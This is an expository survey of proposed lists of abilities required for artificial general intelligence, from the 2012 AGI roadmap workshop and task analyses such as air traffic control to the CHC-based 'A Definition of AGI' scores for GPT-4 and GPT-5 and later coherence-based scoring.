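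They were wary of competitions for the same reason, since contest organisers must decide which tasks come first or count most. They also allowed researchers to skip low-level abilities for the time being. In one proposed test, set in a high-school classroom, the system would receive a ready-made symbolic description of the room instead of video, and hidden staff could do the speech recognition if no program was good enough.

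The workshop participants proposed a procedure for producing tests rather than an order for the competency areas. Designers start with a scenario, which consists of an environment, the tasks to perform there, and some assumptions about how the system interacts with its surroundings. They then go through the competency areas and write tasks that require one or more of them in that environment. Each task also needs a measure of performance, preferably a numerical one. The list is meant to stop designers from choosing an environment and then testing only what is easy to test in it.

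One of the ten sample tasks that Adams and colleagues gave shows how easily a test can assume human habits. To test a robot's episodic memory, an examiner asks it about moments when it received an unusually large or small reward. The robot should answer significantly more accurately than it does about moments chosen at random. People tend to remember striking events best, but a robot that remembered every moment perfectly would fail, because it would answer both kinds of question equally well.

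A developer could also defeat the procedure with a bundle of special-purpose programs and a switch that selects the right one for each task, which the authors called the "big switch statement". They answered that many of the competencies involve learning and generalisation, so even the separate programs would have to learn a good deal. That makes cheating harder, but it does not turn the bundle into one intelligence. More helpfully, they also recommended using a few dozen closely related tasks in an environment that the developers do not know in advance, such as an arbitrary preschool instead of a particular one.

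### Learning to read as a test

Adams and colleagues placed six scenarios on their chart, including learning unfamiliar video games and making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. In the reading scenario, a system works through a primary school reading curriculum and takes the tests that schools give to children.

This involves more than processing text. The first books are picture books, and in some of them the pictures carry most of the story. The system has to recognise the characters, match them to the names in the text and work out from a single frozen pose what each of them is doing. Later books have chapters, and their pictures only add to the text. By then the pupil has to play four roles that reading teachers distinguish:

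- A *code breaker* turns writing into speech and speech into writing.
- A *meaning maker* understands what a text states and what it implies.
- A *text user* recognises whether a text is fact or fiction and reads it accordingly, for information or for plot and character.
- A *text critic* asks what the author wanted to achieve, whether the text is fair and accurate, and whether the book could have been better.

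Language understanding researchers were mostly familiar with the first three roles. The text critic was new to them because it requires reasoning about the text, its author and the reader's own reaction to it. This role is a good test of metacognition (R8).

The scenario meets most of Laird and Wray's characteristics easily, but Adams and colleagues acknowledged that it strains three:

- **A dynamic environment (C2).** The page does not change while the system reads it. Their reply is that the system still has to reason about a changing world, the one in the story.
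- **Novel tasks (C5).** The curriculum is fixed in advance. Their reply is that each task is new to the system when it gets there.
- **Other agents (C4).** Other people affect the system's performance only if the curriculum includes group exercises, as some do.

The reply about C2 is weak. Laird and Wray's argument that an agent must sometimes decide quickly (R9) depends on the world changing while the agent thinks. Events in a story don't advance while the reader thinks, so a system that needed an hour for every decision could get full marks in reading and still be too slow to work in a kitchen.

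The reply about C5 has become weaker since 2012. It assumes that the pupil has never seen the schoolbooks and becomes a better reader over several years, so that the course would also test incremental learning (R11). A large language model has already processed an enormous amount of text, which may include the schoolbooks and the answers, so it could pass the final test without learning anything from the course. To test learning, an examiner would now have to use material that the model cannot have seen and measure how much its results improve during the course.

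Reading also leaves some of the fourteen areas untouched. It hardly involves actuation and does not involve taste or smell. Under the authors' rule that tasks must cover every area, the reading scenario cannot be a complete test of AGI, so a developer would have to combine it with other scenarios.

### What became of the roadmap

According to Gruetzemacher and Paradice, in *Toward Mapping the Paths to AGI*, the organisers had hoped for something more like a road and were disappointed to end up with something more like a mountain, with many ways up and no way to tell from the bottom which is easiest. Participants had found it hard to agree on a direction because each advocated a roadmap that suited their own system. Leaving the competencies unordered had kept the participants' support, but it also meant that the roadmap did not include a recommended route to AGI.

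Ten years after the workshop, Gruetzemacher and Paradice found that some of AI's most impressive advances had been in learning video games and in reading, which together made up more than half of the roadmap. They thought the amount of true progress was debatable. One reason for doubt is that the roadmap required a single system that could learn many games, including ones its developers had never seen, but AlphaStar, one of the advances they cited, was built to play *StarCraft II*.

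Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a survey of the field, presented the list again and accepted that other people would draw up different ones. He concluded that it may be fairly simple to recognise human-level AGI once it exists, for example by having a robot graduate from university, but that measures of partial progress remain "controversial and problematic". That criticism applies to the percentages published under his name two years earlier. The same year, Goertzel and Yu (2014), in *From here to AGI*, proposed a roadmap based on a single architecture. Developers would apply it to six areas at once, including robotics, genomics and theorem proving, and might finish within a decade. This roadmap gave up the neutrality between designs that the Knoxville group had worked hard to preserve.

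Adams, Banavar and Campbell (2016), in *I-athlon*, proposed a decathlon for AI systems and described 21 possible events, such as understanding diagrams, translating languages and putting shuffled video frames back in order. Memory, attention and motivation, three of the fourteen areas of 2012, have no event of their own. The three authors again made no claim to completeness, and noted that their events were not all at the same level of abstraction. Adams had never advocated a particular list, but the change shows how much the choice of items depends on the purpose. The I-athlon needed events that a computer could generate and score automatically, and a translation is much easier to score than altruism.

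Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016) took the fourteen areas more seriously as an account of intelligence. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* suggested that defining intelligence as a set of competencies and behaviours may be more practical than searching for one definition. They agreed that no comprehensive list exists, but used the workshop's areas to chart what 84 cognitive architectures had demonstrated. Their survey credits an architecture with every ability shown by any agent built in it, because publications often do not make clear whether the architecture or the agent supplied the ability. Soar, for example, gets credit for the perceptual system that engineers built for Rosie, an agent built in Soar. An architecture can therefore appear to cover many areas even if no single agent has combined them.

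### Eight tables of human abilities

Adams and colleagues had named refining the competency areas as one of the next steps. Jerald Kralik attempted this in two papers that the AGI Society lists for its 2022 conference, both titled "Toward a Comprehensive List of Necessary Abilities for Human Intelligence". He thought psychology, neuroscience and machine learning had produced enough evidence to attempt a comprehensive list, and disagreed that one was beyond current science. He also thought an explicit list would make omissions easier to spot.

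Kralik gathered well-established mental processes from leading textbooks and arranged them in eight tables, with 29 main abilities under twelve headings. The list runs roughly from input to output. The first paper goes from arousal and emotion through perception, attention and memory to the construction of knowledge, and the second covers the use of that knowledge. Like the workshop, he allowed abilities to overlap, but he did so on purpose because he preferred listing an ability twice to missing it.

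Kralik's most unusual decision was to begin with what he called the need to care. His table on this covers arousal, emotion, motivation and similar states, which he thought affect even the highest levels of thinking. He pointed out that the same work can look clear one day and incomprehensible another, and that strong coffee changes how well people think. In his view, a mind perceives and attends only once it has a reason to, so caring has to come first. The workshop had also included emotion and motivation, but had given them no special place.

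A list drawn from textbooks is less likely to miss a well-studied human ability than one drawn from the memories of a dozen workshop participants, but textbooks are a poor guide to which abilities are necessary. A process gets into a psychology textbook because researchers have found it in people. The effect of coffee, for example, shows that human thinking depends on arousal, but not that all thinking does. Kralik argued only that full human capability requires every ability in the tables. He treated it as a separate question whether a machine would need to care about anything if its algorithms already reflected human interests.

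## Lists derived by analysing a single task, 2017 to 2018

In *Requirements for General Intelligence*, Bieger and Thórisson (2018), of Reykjavik University, proposed to start as software engineers do, by studying the work a program will have to perform and listing what that work requires. They objected that most earlier lists rested on researchers' intuitions and gave little guidance on how to build a system, though Laird and Wray, whom they cited, had at least reasoned from the characteristics of environments.

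They chose air traffic control and concentrated on arrival control, in which controllers keep incoming aircraft a minimum distance apart without wasting time. The task suited them because mistakes can kill hundreds of people, the rules can change from one day to the next, and the narrow AI of the time could not easily do it well.

### From a job to a requirement

Their argument has three premises and a conclusion, where R stands for any requirement on the list:

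1. People do air traffic control.
2. An AGI could in principle learn anything a person can, so it could learn air traffic control.
3. Nothing can do air traffic control without R.
4. Therefore an AGI must have R.

Bieger and Thórisson claimed only that their requirements were necessary, and described the set as "neither necessarily sufficient nor complete". It has 19 items in four groups:

- Ways of learning (four items). The system has to learn from examples with known answers, from data without any feedback, from rewards and from teaching, which includes watching a controller work.
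- Cumulative learning (five items). It has to learn more than one task, learn in real time, keep learning throughout its working life, build new knowledge on old, and learn from very few examples.
- Flexibility (seven items). It has to cope with unforeseen situations, adapt when people change the rules, take on new tasks through teaching alone, manage its time, and accept inputs and outputs that vary in number. It must also recognise its own limits and alert a person, and let its user switch off individual tasks.
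- Understanding of how it reaches decisions (three items). People have to be able to read what it has learned, trace its decisions, and verify its functions in small pieces.

The item about changed rules shows how Bieger and Thórisson derived a requirement from the job. Suppose controllers have to keep aircraft at the same height five nautical miles apart, and one morning a directive raises the distance to six. A human controller reads the directive and leaves more room from the next aircraft onwards. A neural network trained on years of recorded arrivals has learned to leave five miles, and it has no single number that an engineer could change to six. Bieger and Thórisson wanted a system that would adapt almost instantly when told the new distance. They would call a system partly adaptive if engineers had to retrain one module, and it would fail if engineers had to retrain everything.

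This requirement is convincing well beyond aviation, because people in almost any job can act on a changed instruction without learning the job again.

### Does the job really require it?

Premise 2 depends on which people an AGI has to match. Many people could not qualify as controllers, so a machine with the abilities of a typical person might not be able to learn the job. The argument works only if an AGI can learn anything that at least one human can learn.

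Premise 3 is harder to establish, because an engineer may find a way to do the task without the supposedly necessary ability. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, tested two programs on a simulated version of the five-month beginners' course at NATS, which controls much of Britain's airspace. One, Hawk, follows rules its developers wrote after interviewing experts, and does not learn by itself. Instructors watched three half-hour exercises, and an assessor then graded four competencies. In January 2025 Hawk was unsatisfactory in all four. Its developers revised the rules, and by August it was satisfactory in planning, controlling and coordination with neighbouring sectors.

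Hawk still failed on safety. It kept the aircraft apart throughout, but trainees must also give instructions that will keep the aircraft apart if no further instructions follow. The assessor counted six cases in which Hawk had not done this, and one unsafe instruction.

A program with none of the listed kinds of learning can therefore do much of a beginner's work. This does not refute Bieger and Thórisson, who argue that learning is needed because rules change and tasks accumulate over time. Three half-hour exercises can hardly test that. Hawk also improved only because people rewrote it. Carvell and colleagues report that no system in operation automates controllers' decisions, so the full job may still require everything in the first three groups.

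The fourth group has a different problem, because human controllers do not have the properties it lists. Nobody can read what a human controller has learned as if it were a program, or verify it piece by piece. If people do the job without these properties, premise 3 is false for them. Bieger and Thórisson themselves explain that trust in human controllers comes from certification, regular evaluation, retraining, limits on working hours and colleagues who notice odd behaviour.

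They included these items because they assumed that a machine would enter the control room gradually and work beside a person. That assumption has held up well. Ryan reported in *Duffy* (2026) that Sean Duffy, the US transportation secretary, said in September 2026 that AI would enter American airspace gradually and under human oversight. Karp and Iannotta reported in *Aerospace America* that the researchers behind Hawk also expected AI to support human controllers before it could work alone. But these items are conditions for trusting a machine with dangerous work, and a machine could have general intelligence without being trusted.

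Other demands of the job depend on how people have organised it. Controllers normally divide airspace into sectors and hand each aircraft over at the boundary. CORDIS, the European Union's research portal, describes an alternative in which each controller looks after certain aircraft throughout one undivided airspace. This would remove much of the work of handing over aircraft. Finck (2023), in *Flight Centric ATC*, reported that exercises showed the arrangement was feasible with an acceptable workload, although controllers needed extra software.

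Most of the 19 requirements would still apply after such a change because they are too general to mention sectors. One possible exception is variable inputs, which Bieger and Thórisson require because the number of aircraft in range keeps changing. An allocator could give each controller a steady number of aircraft, but others would still come and go nearby. Even in today's sectors, the job does not strictly require variable inputs, because an engineer could supply a fixed table with 200 rows and leave the spare rows blank.

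### How existing approaches scored

Bieger and Thórisson rated eight approaches by inspecting their designs, without running any of them. They judged whether each design met a requirement more or less as it stood, could meet it with some effort, or did not meet it.

| Approach | How it works | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | Adjust connection strengths using many examples | Fail almost every requirement; opaque, and forget old tasks |
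| Reinforcement learning | Learns from rewards and punishments | Learns while acting, but people cannot interpret the result |
| Hierarchical reinforcement learning | Splits a task into smaller ones | Can reuse subtasks, but designers usually have to specify them |
| Classifier systems | Evolve a set of rules | Readable, but poor with long-delayed rewards |
| Inductive programming | Infers programs from examples | Readable, but a programmer must supply much of the program |
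| Decision trees | Sort cases through a series of questions | Easy to understand, but little learning carries over between branches |
| NARS | Reasons from experience with uncertain knowledge | Meets every requirement or could be adapted to do so |
| AERA | Builds and links many small models of cause and effect | Demonstrations cover many of the requirements |

NARS (the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System) and AERA (the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture) did far better than the other approaches. Six of the eight approaches received no credit for lifelong learning, robustness to change, growth through teaching or handling time.

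Thórisson had helped develop AERA. Unlike Anderson and Lebiere, he and Bieger scored it directly against its rivals, with no outside rater. The list also shares ideas with the two designs that scored highest. Its item on building new knowledge on old requires a system to be ready to revise anything it knows, because the physical world is "non-axiomatic", the word that gives NARS its name.

The high marks are therefore mostly evidence that the designers of NARS and AERA had aimed for the properties on the list. They are not evidence that either system could control aircraft. Bieger and Thórisson estimated that a graduate student with expert help would need about a year to learn NARS well enough to produce a version for their project. They found AERA just as complex and less well documented.

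Their low marks for neural networks have more independent support, since other researchers had also criticised such networks for forgetting. But they called it "out of the question" for neural networks to learn from a single example while in operation, and language models can now often follow one example in a prompt.

*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models in realistic radio exchanges and found that they often sounded like controllers without making correct decisions. When given a worked transcript as an example, eight models used wording closer to a human controller's, but their scores from a judge did not improve. The models did better when they received the true record of the conversation so far, which suggests that their own accumulated errors caused much of the trouble. This supports Bieger and Thórisson's doubts about neural networks in air traffic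 control, but it is not evidence for the two systems they preferred.

### A robot's errand

A year before the air traffic control study, Sekora, Barham and colleagues analysed an imaginary task in *Anatomy of a Task* (2017). At 11:30 a researcher asks a robot called Robbie to fetch a book from room 128 by noon. Maintenance work has closed a corridor, so Robbie plans another route. The door that should be 128 reads 123. Robbie checks the doors on either side, finds 126 and 130, and works out that the 3 is an 8 with its left side rubbed away.

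The door has a handle, and Robbie has never learned about handles. Robbie phones the researcher, who sends a video of someone opening a door. Inside, hundreds of books cover the floor. Robbie calculates that it probably cannot find the right one in time and phones again, and the researcher calls off the errand. Robbie goes back to the maths problem it was working on.

Sekora and colleagues marked the capabilities that Robbie uses at each point and sorted the resulting 33 into five groups: interaction, knowledge and learning, planning and action, real-world conditions such as deadlines, and distinctions such as the one between self and other. When the number on the door is wrong, for example, Robbie has to detect the anomaly and have a strategy for dealing with it. Unlike Bieger and Thórisson, they left out everything about a system's design, including whether its parts need to communicate.

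Writing a story allows much more freedom than choosing a job to analyse. Bieger and Thórisson chose air traffic control but did not decide that its rules would change daily, whereas Sekora and colleagues decided what would go wrong for Robbie. Three capabilities have markers only in an alternative ending, in which Robbie stays to tidy the room: identifying other people's needs, being helpful and rearranging priorities. Eleven others have no marker anywhere in the story, including forgetting and relearning, and telling parts from wholes. Sekora and colleagues explained that most of these underlie the action but are not the focus of any paragraph. That may be true, but it means they still relied on intuition for a third of the list.

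They wrote that a smart robot would probably need most of the 33 capabilities, and that they had probably missed some. They thought the list covered most of Newell's criteria, except those on development, evolution and the brain, which they considered specific to human minds. They had planned to rate Soar, ACT-R and other systems, but decided that a fair analysis would take too much space and invited the developers to do it. They rated only their own reasoning program, ALMA, which had or at least addressed many of the capabilities. They said this was perhaps to be expected, since some of the same people had worked on both the program and the list.

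### Testing requirements by experiment

Both groups of authors judged systems from what they knew of the designs. In *AGITB*, Šprogar (2025) instead offered an automatic test for each of twelve requirements he proposed as necessary for AGI. He based them on ideas about how the brain's cortex processes signals, rather than on a task.

In the tests, a system receives a stream of inputs, each consisting of ten bits, each 1 or 0, and has to predict the next input at each step without being told what the signals mean. A bit that is 1 must return to 0 at the next step, much as a neuron rests after firing. A single bit therefore has 34 possible histories over seven steps, and ten bits together have 34¹⁰, or about two quadrillion, far too many for a system to memorise.

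Among other requirements, the system must start with no knowledge of its environment and be able to learn simple sequences even after a long history of random inputs. It must also learn a rule, such as that the whole pattern moves sideways at each step, and apply it to new patterns. The system has to pass all twelve tests. Tests with random inputs are run 5,000 times, and a single failure fails the system.

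A small neural network that learned from each input as it arrived did not pass. After a long run of random inputs, it could lose the ability to learn even a two-step sequence, and it did not generalise the sideways movement. Šprogar then tried to defeat his own tests with a learner that combined a network, statistics about which bits tend to follow which, a switch between the two, and a built-in preference for explaining changes as movements of the whole pattern. After he adjusted it in response to its failures, it passed all twelve tests, but he does not consider it intelligent in any meaningful sense. He knows of no system that has passed without relying on knowledge of the tests.

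A narrow system that truly met all twelve requirements would show that they are not sufficient, which Šprogar already accepts. He writes that such a system would refute the claim that they are necessary, but only a general intelligence that failed one of them would do that.

Adult humans may be an example, since they start new tasks with knowledge of the world. Šprogar suggests that people plausibly meet this requirement only when the cortex begins to develop. But if the requirement applies at the start of a system's existence, a language model may also meet it before its training begins. His test cannot settle this, because it only compares fresh copies of a system with one another, and copies with the same built-in knowledge will pass.

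## Ten domains from human intelligence testing, 2025

Psychologists have measured differences in people's mental abilities for more than a century, and *A Definition of AGI* draws its list of required abilities from their results. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published it in October 2025 with 32 co-authors, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus and the psychologist Kevin McGrew. They defined AGI as an AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" at least match those of a well-educated adult.

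That sentence is too vague to test, so they divided it into ten domains worth ten points each. A system that scores all 100 points counts as an AGI. The domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a hierarchy of human mental abilities that psychologists built mainly through factor analysis. Whether the list is better founded than earlier ones therefore depends on what psychologists can learn about people from factor analysis, and on whether those findings also apply to machines.

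### Finding abilities in test scores

Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains correlations among many test scores by a few underlying dimensions, called factors. Suppose 1,000 adults take four tests: vocabulary, general knowledge, mental rotation (recognising a shape after someone has turned it) and paper folding (predicting how a folded and punched sheet will look when opened). A correlation of 1 between two tests would mean that their scores rise and fall in perfect step, and a correlation of 0 that they are unrelated. Imagine these results:

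| | Vocabulary | Knowledge | Rotation | Folding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Knowledge | 0.64 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Rotation | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Folding | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1 |

All the correlations are positive, so people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. But the tests also fall into two pairs, which a single factor cannot explain. If one factor explained the correlations among all four tests, the correlation between any two would be the product of their loadings, which measure how strongly each test depends on the factor. The product of the two correlations within the pairs would then equal the product of two correlations across them. In the table, the product within pairs is about 0.41 (0.64 × 0.64), while the product across pairs is about 0.10 (0.32 × 0.32).

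Two factors fit the correlations exactly if vocabulary and knowledge each have a loading of 0.8 on a verbal factor, rotation and folding each have a loading of 0.8 on a spatial factor, and the two factors correlate at 0.5. Two tests of the same kind then correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and two of different kinds at 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. In a larger study with several correlated factors, an analyst can repeat the procedure on the factors and place a more general factor above them.

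The method can only find abilities in which people differ. Nearly every adult knows that a cup will fall if someone lets go of it. A test of such knowledge would give almost everyone the same score, so it would not correlate with other tests or contribute to any factor, however important the knowledge is.

### How psychologists built CHC theory

The English psychologist Charles Spearman began developing factor analysis in 1904, after finding that schoolchildren's marks in different subjects were positively correlated. He attributed this to a single general factor, which he called *g*. In the 1940s Raymond Cattell divided it into fluid intelligence, which people use to solve unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, which they acquire through education and experience. His student John Horn added other broad abilities, such as visual and auditory processing.

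In 1993 John Carroll published a reanalysis of more than 460 sets of test data. He arranged the results in three levels, with dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, eight broad ones above them and *g* at the top. In the late 1990s McGrew combined Carroll's hierarchy with the Cattell-Horn model. According to *A Definition of AGI*, almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to people individually have since moved towards the combined theory.

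The theory has kept changing. The combined version treats mathematics as one broad ability and reading and writing as another, which Carroll did not. In 2018 McGrew and Joel Schneider divided long-term memory into storing information and retrieving it. The AGI list reflects both changes, with separate domains for mathematics, for reading and writing, for storage and for retrieval.

### What the psychologists dispute

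Carroll and Horn, two of the researchers the theory is named after, disagreed about its top level, *g*. Carroll thought *g* was a real ability, whereas Horn thought it was only a product of the statistics. The correlations do not show which of them was right, because they could also arise if separate abilities helped one another to develop, as when reading builds vocabulary and vocabulary makes reading easier.

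Some psychologists reject the idea of general intelligence. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, Gary Lupyan argued that intelligence tests capture current cultural values and conditions. Schoolchildren now learn programming and calculus, which hardly anyone could have learned a few hundred years ago, but Lupyan does not think this makes them more intelligent than their ancestors. Alison Gopnik told the magazine that abilities can conflict. Young children's minds change quickly, which makes them fast learners but poor long-term planners.

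Other critics accept *g* but doubt the level of broad abilities below it. Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom argued in 2019 that most of what intelligence tests reliably measure is the general factor, and that separate scores for the broad abilities, such as a ten-part profile, therefore add little to the total score.

That criticism matters less for machines, because their abilities are far more uneven than a person's. Horn's and Gopnik's doubts matter more, because they suggest that a single total may not measure anything. Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC the most empirically validated model of human cognition. They cite two articles on its limitations, one by Canivez and Youngstrom, but do not discuss the objections.

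### The ten domains

The table shows how each domain's ten points are divided, with a sample task and the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain | Parts and their points | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture (2 each) | Name the "Big Five" personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words 1; comprehension, writing, English usage (3 each) | Count the r's in "raspberry" | 6 | 10 |
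| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus (2 each) | Find the critical points of a function | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Induction 4, deduction 2, understanding other minds 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | Plan a 14-day trip around fixed flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Visual 4, textual 2, auditory 2, across senses 2 | Put four nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
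| Long-term memory storage | Associations 4, meaning 3, exact recall 3 | Describe the plot of a story read two days ago | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding hallucinations 4 | List uses for a pencil in one minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perception 4, generation 3, reasoning 2, scanning 1 | Say which part of an aeroplane is missing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech recognition 4, voice 3, speech sounds, rhythm, musical judgement (1 each) | Decide whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
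| Speed | Ten simple tasks (1 each) | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | | **27** | **57** |

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the domains equally, both to reward breadth and because they did not know which abilities matter most in an AI. Weights within the domains vary widely. Planning earns one point, the same as recognising letters and words, while transcribing speech earns four.

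"A Definition of AGI" describes tasks rather than giving a fixed set of questions, so anyone can try the tasks on a system and grade the results. Two graders may therefore reach different totals. Many parts have a numerical threshold. A top mark in an Advanced Placement exam, which American pupils take for college credit, earns a point for that subject, and two sciences are enough for full marks in science. For induction, the system has to complete the patterns in an established human test, Raven's Progressive Matrices. It takes the test once with pictures and once with verbal descriptions, and each version earns two points at the 90th human percentile or one point at the 50th.

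Hendrycks and colleagues took the outline of their list from CHC, but filled in part of it by judgement, with tasks that have little basis in human testing. Avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, is worth four points, although the paper does not match it to any narrow CHC ability. Generating images is worth three points. They admit that people often need tools to produce a complicated picture, but include the task as a measure of imagination.

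### One domain down to its test items

Both models scored zero in long-term memory storage. The tester must present the material in one session and ask about it in another, with external tools such as internet search switched off. Otherwise a model could pass by rereading the conversation, which uses working memory.

The four points for associations cover three abilities:

- *Linking information across senses* earns two points. The system hears several voices, each with a name, and has to name the voices after "48 hours' worth of experiences".
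- *Remembering preferences and corrections* earns one. A user mentions weighing 160 pounds instead of 155. A week later the system has to use the new figure to calculate the user's body mass index without a reminder.
- *Remembering a procedure* earns one. The user teaches the system a cipher and gives it a name. Two days later the system has to encrypt a message when it hears only the name.

Under memory for meaning, a system can earn one point each for stories, films and past events. In the story test, it reads a 3,000-word story with interlocking plots. It later answers questions about the characters' motives and the central conflict, which do not require it to remember exact sentences.

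Exact recall is worth three points, one each for short sequences, sets and designs. One test of sets uses a list of 10 to 20 words. To pass, a system must recall at least 90 per cent of the list, and at least 90 per cent of the words in its answer must be correct. With a 20-word list, a system that recalls 18 words and adds two wrong ones passes, but one that adds three wrong ones fails because only 18 of its 21 words are correct.

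An ordinary adult would find several of these tests difficult, especially the word list. Remembering a colleague's preferences for a week is much easier, and it is the kind of learning on the job that Voss wanted from an AGI.

### What the scores show

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Visual and auditory processing accounted for ten of those points, because the version of GPT-4 that Hendrycks and colleagues graded could not process images or audio. Reasoning accounted for seven and mathematics for six. Scores for memory storage, memory retrieval and speed did not change.

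An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total of 58. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) used that total. Its scores for the nine domains other than working memory match the current ones, so the extra point must have been in working memory.

The total depends more heavily on how psychologists divide the mind into domains. With the same performance, GPT-5 would average 47 per cent over eight domains if general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics were equal thirds of one domain, and 61 per cent over nine if storage and retrieval were still a single domain.

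Adam Khoja, one of the 33 authors, examined the missing points with the writer Laura Hiscott in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025). They expected ordinary research and engineering to supply most of them. On a test of spatial reasoning, for instance, an OpenAI model from May 2024 had scored 43.8 per cent and GPT-5 scored 70.8, against a human average of 88.9. Only long-term storage seemed to need a breakthrough, which they thought might be about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. Khoja put the chance of a publicly released model scoring above 95 at 50 per cent by the end of 2028 and 80 per cent by the end of 2030. He later said newer models had made him more confident.

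No scores for those newer models seem to have appeared, and in August 2026 the project's website still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but he named no definition. Although Marcus had signed *A Definition of AGI*, he answered Huang with a different test, ten tasks he had devised with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

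The adaptation part of the reasoning domain tests whether a system can discover an unstated rule from feedback and notice when the rule changes. GPT-5 scored zero. Hendrycks and colleagues relate this ability to ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, a newer model, scored 62.7 per cent with standard software around it and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. If Astra did equally well on the card-sorting test that Hendrycks and colleagues specify for adaptation, its AGI score would rise by one point.

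### Nine perfect scores and a zero

Compensability is the degree to which a high score on one ability can make up for a low score on another. Adding up points makes the ten domains fully compensable. A system with 100 per cent in nine domains and zero in the tenth has an average of

(9 × 100 + 0) ÷ 10 = 90 per cent.

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. Since anything multiplied by zero is zero, the same system's geometric mean is

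(100⁹ × 0)^(1/10) = 0.

A system with 90 per cent in every domain has a mean of 90 by either method.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem, writing that a system with a score of 90 and no long-term storage would suffer from a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing its score in each of the ten domains, which they call its cognitive profile, along with the total. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts. That comparison supports using the geometric mean better than it supports the sum they use.

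Under the strict definition, the same systems count as AGI whichever average is used, because a score of 100 requires full marks in every domain. The choice of average does affect claims about progress and any threshold below 100. For example, Khoja's forecast concerns scores above 95, and a system could reach 95 with half marks in one domain and full marks in the other nine.

### Fourati's alternative score

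Fares Fourati, a researcher at KAUST in Saudi Arabia, wanted a score that rewards balance. He used a family of averages,

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p),

in which the s's are the domain scores and p sets the compensability. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which punishes low scores more severely still. For a system with scores of 90 and 10 in two domains, the three averages are 50, 30 and 18.

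Fourati averaged the results over all values of p from −1 to 1 and called this average a measure of coherence.

| Measure | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 27 | 58 |
| p = 0.5 | 16 | 50 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0 | 16 |
| p = −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Coherence score | 7 | 24 |

GPT-5 scored zero for storage, so its geometric mean should be zero. Fourati obtained 16 by replacing zeros with a tiny positive number. A number a thousand times smaller would have given 8. The coherence score is less sensitive to this choice, but a single zero still lowers it sharply, and the system with nine perfect domains would score only about 38.

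His measure is also very sensitive to small improvements in the lowest scores. If the tenth domain of that system rose from zero to 1 per cent, its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 63, while its ordinary average would rise by a tenth of a point. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30 per cent on storage and is otherwise unchanged. Its ordinary average would rise three points to 61, but its geometric mean would more than triple, from 16 to about 55. It is hard to believe that a modest memory would increase a system's general intelligence that much.

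Fourati points out that GPT-5's coherence score of 24 is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles, where two versions scored about 18 and 10 per cent. The two scales are unrelated, so the match may be a coincidence. There is no such match in his second example, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a coherence score of 67 on 17 benchmarks but solved only 31.1 per cent of ARC-AGI-2.

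Fourati argues for balance partly from human evidence, citing the positive correlations among people's abilities and findings that a weak working memory limits reasoning. The correlations show that abilities usually occur together, but they don't show that a mind needs all of them. Henry Molaison, an American patient who could form almost no new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, still scored normally on intelligence tests. He could reason and hold a conversation, but he could not live independently. Whether a zero for memory should cancel his other abilities depends on whether general intelligence means what a mind can do in an hour or over years.

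### Human tests given to machines

A test that measures one ability in people may measure another in a machine. Before *A Definition of AGI* appeared, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told *Scientific American* that a machine that scores well on a human exam cannot necessarily do what a person with that score can do. A person who passes the bar exam has usually learned to reason about cases, but a model that passes might have seen similar questions in training.

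Psychologists use Raven's matrices, for example, to test reasoning, because most people can see the shapes easily. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text, so the picture versions largely tested the models' vision. Khoja and Hiscott also describe an engineer who enlarged some ARC puzzles without changing their logic and found that models did much worse.

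Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They advise graders to rephrase questions in case a model has memorised the answers. They also concede that reasoning tests predict people's performance on other tests but may not do so for AI, so they treat Raven's matrices only as a direct measure of abstract reasoning.

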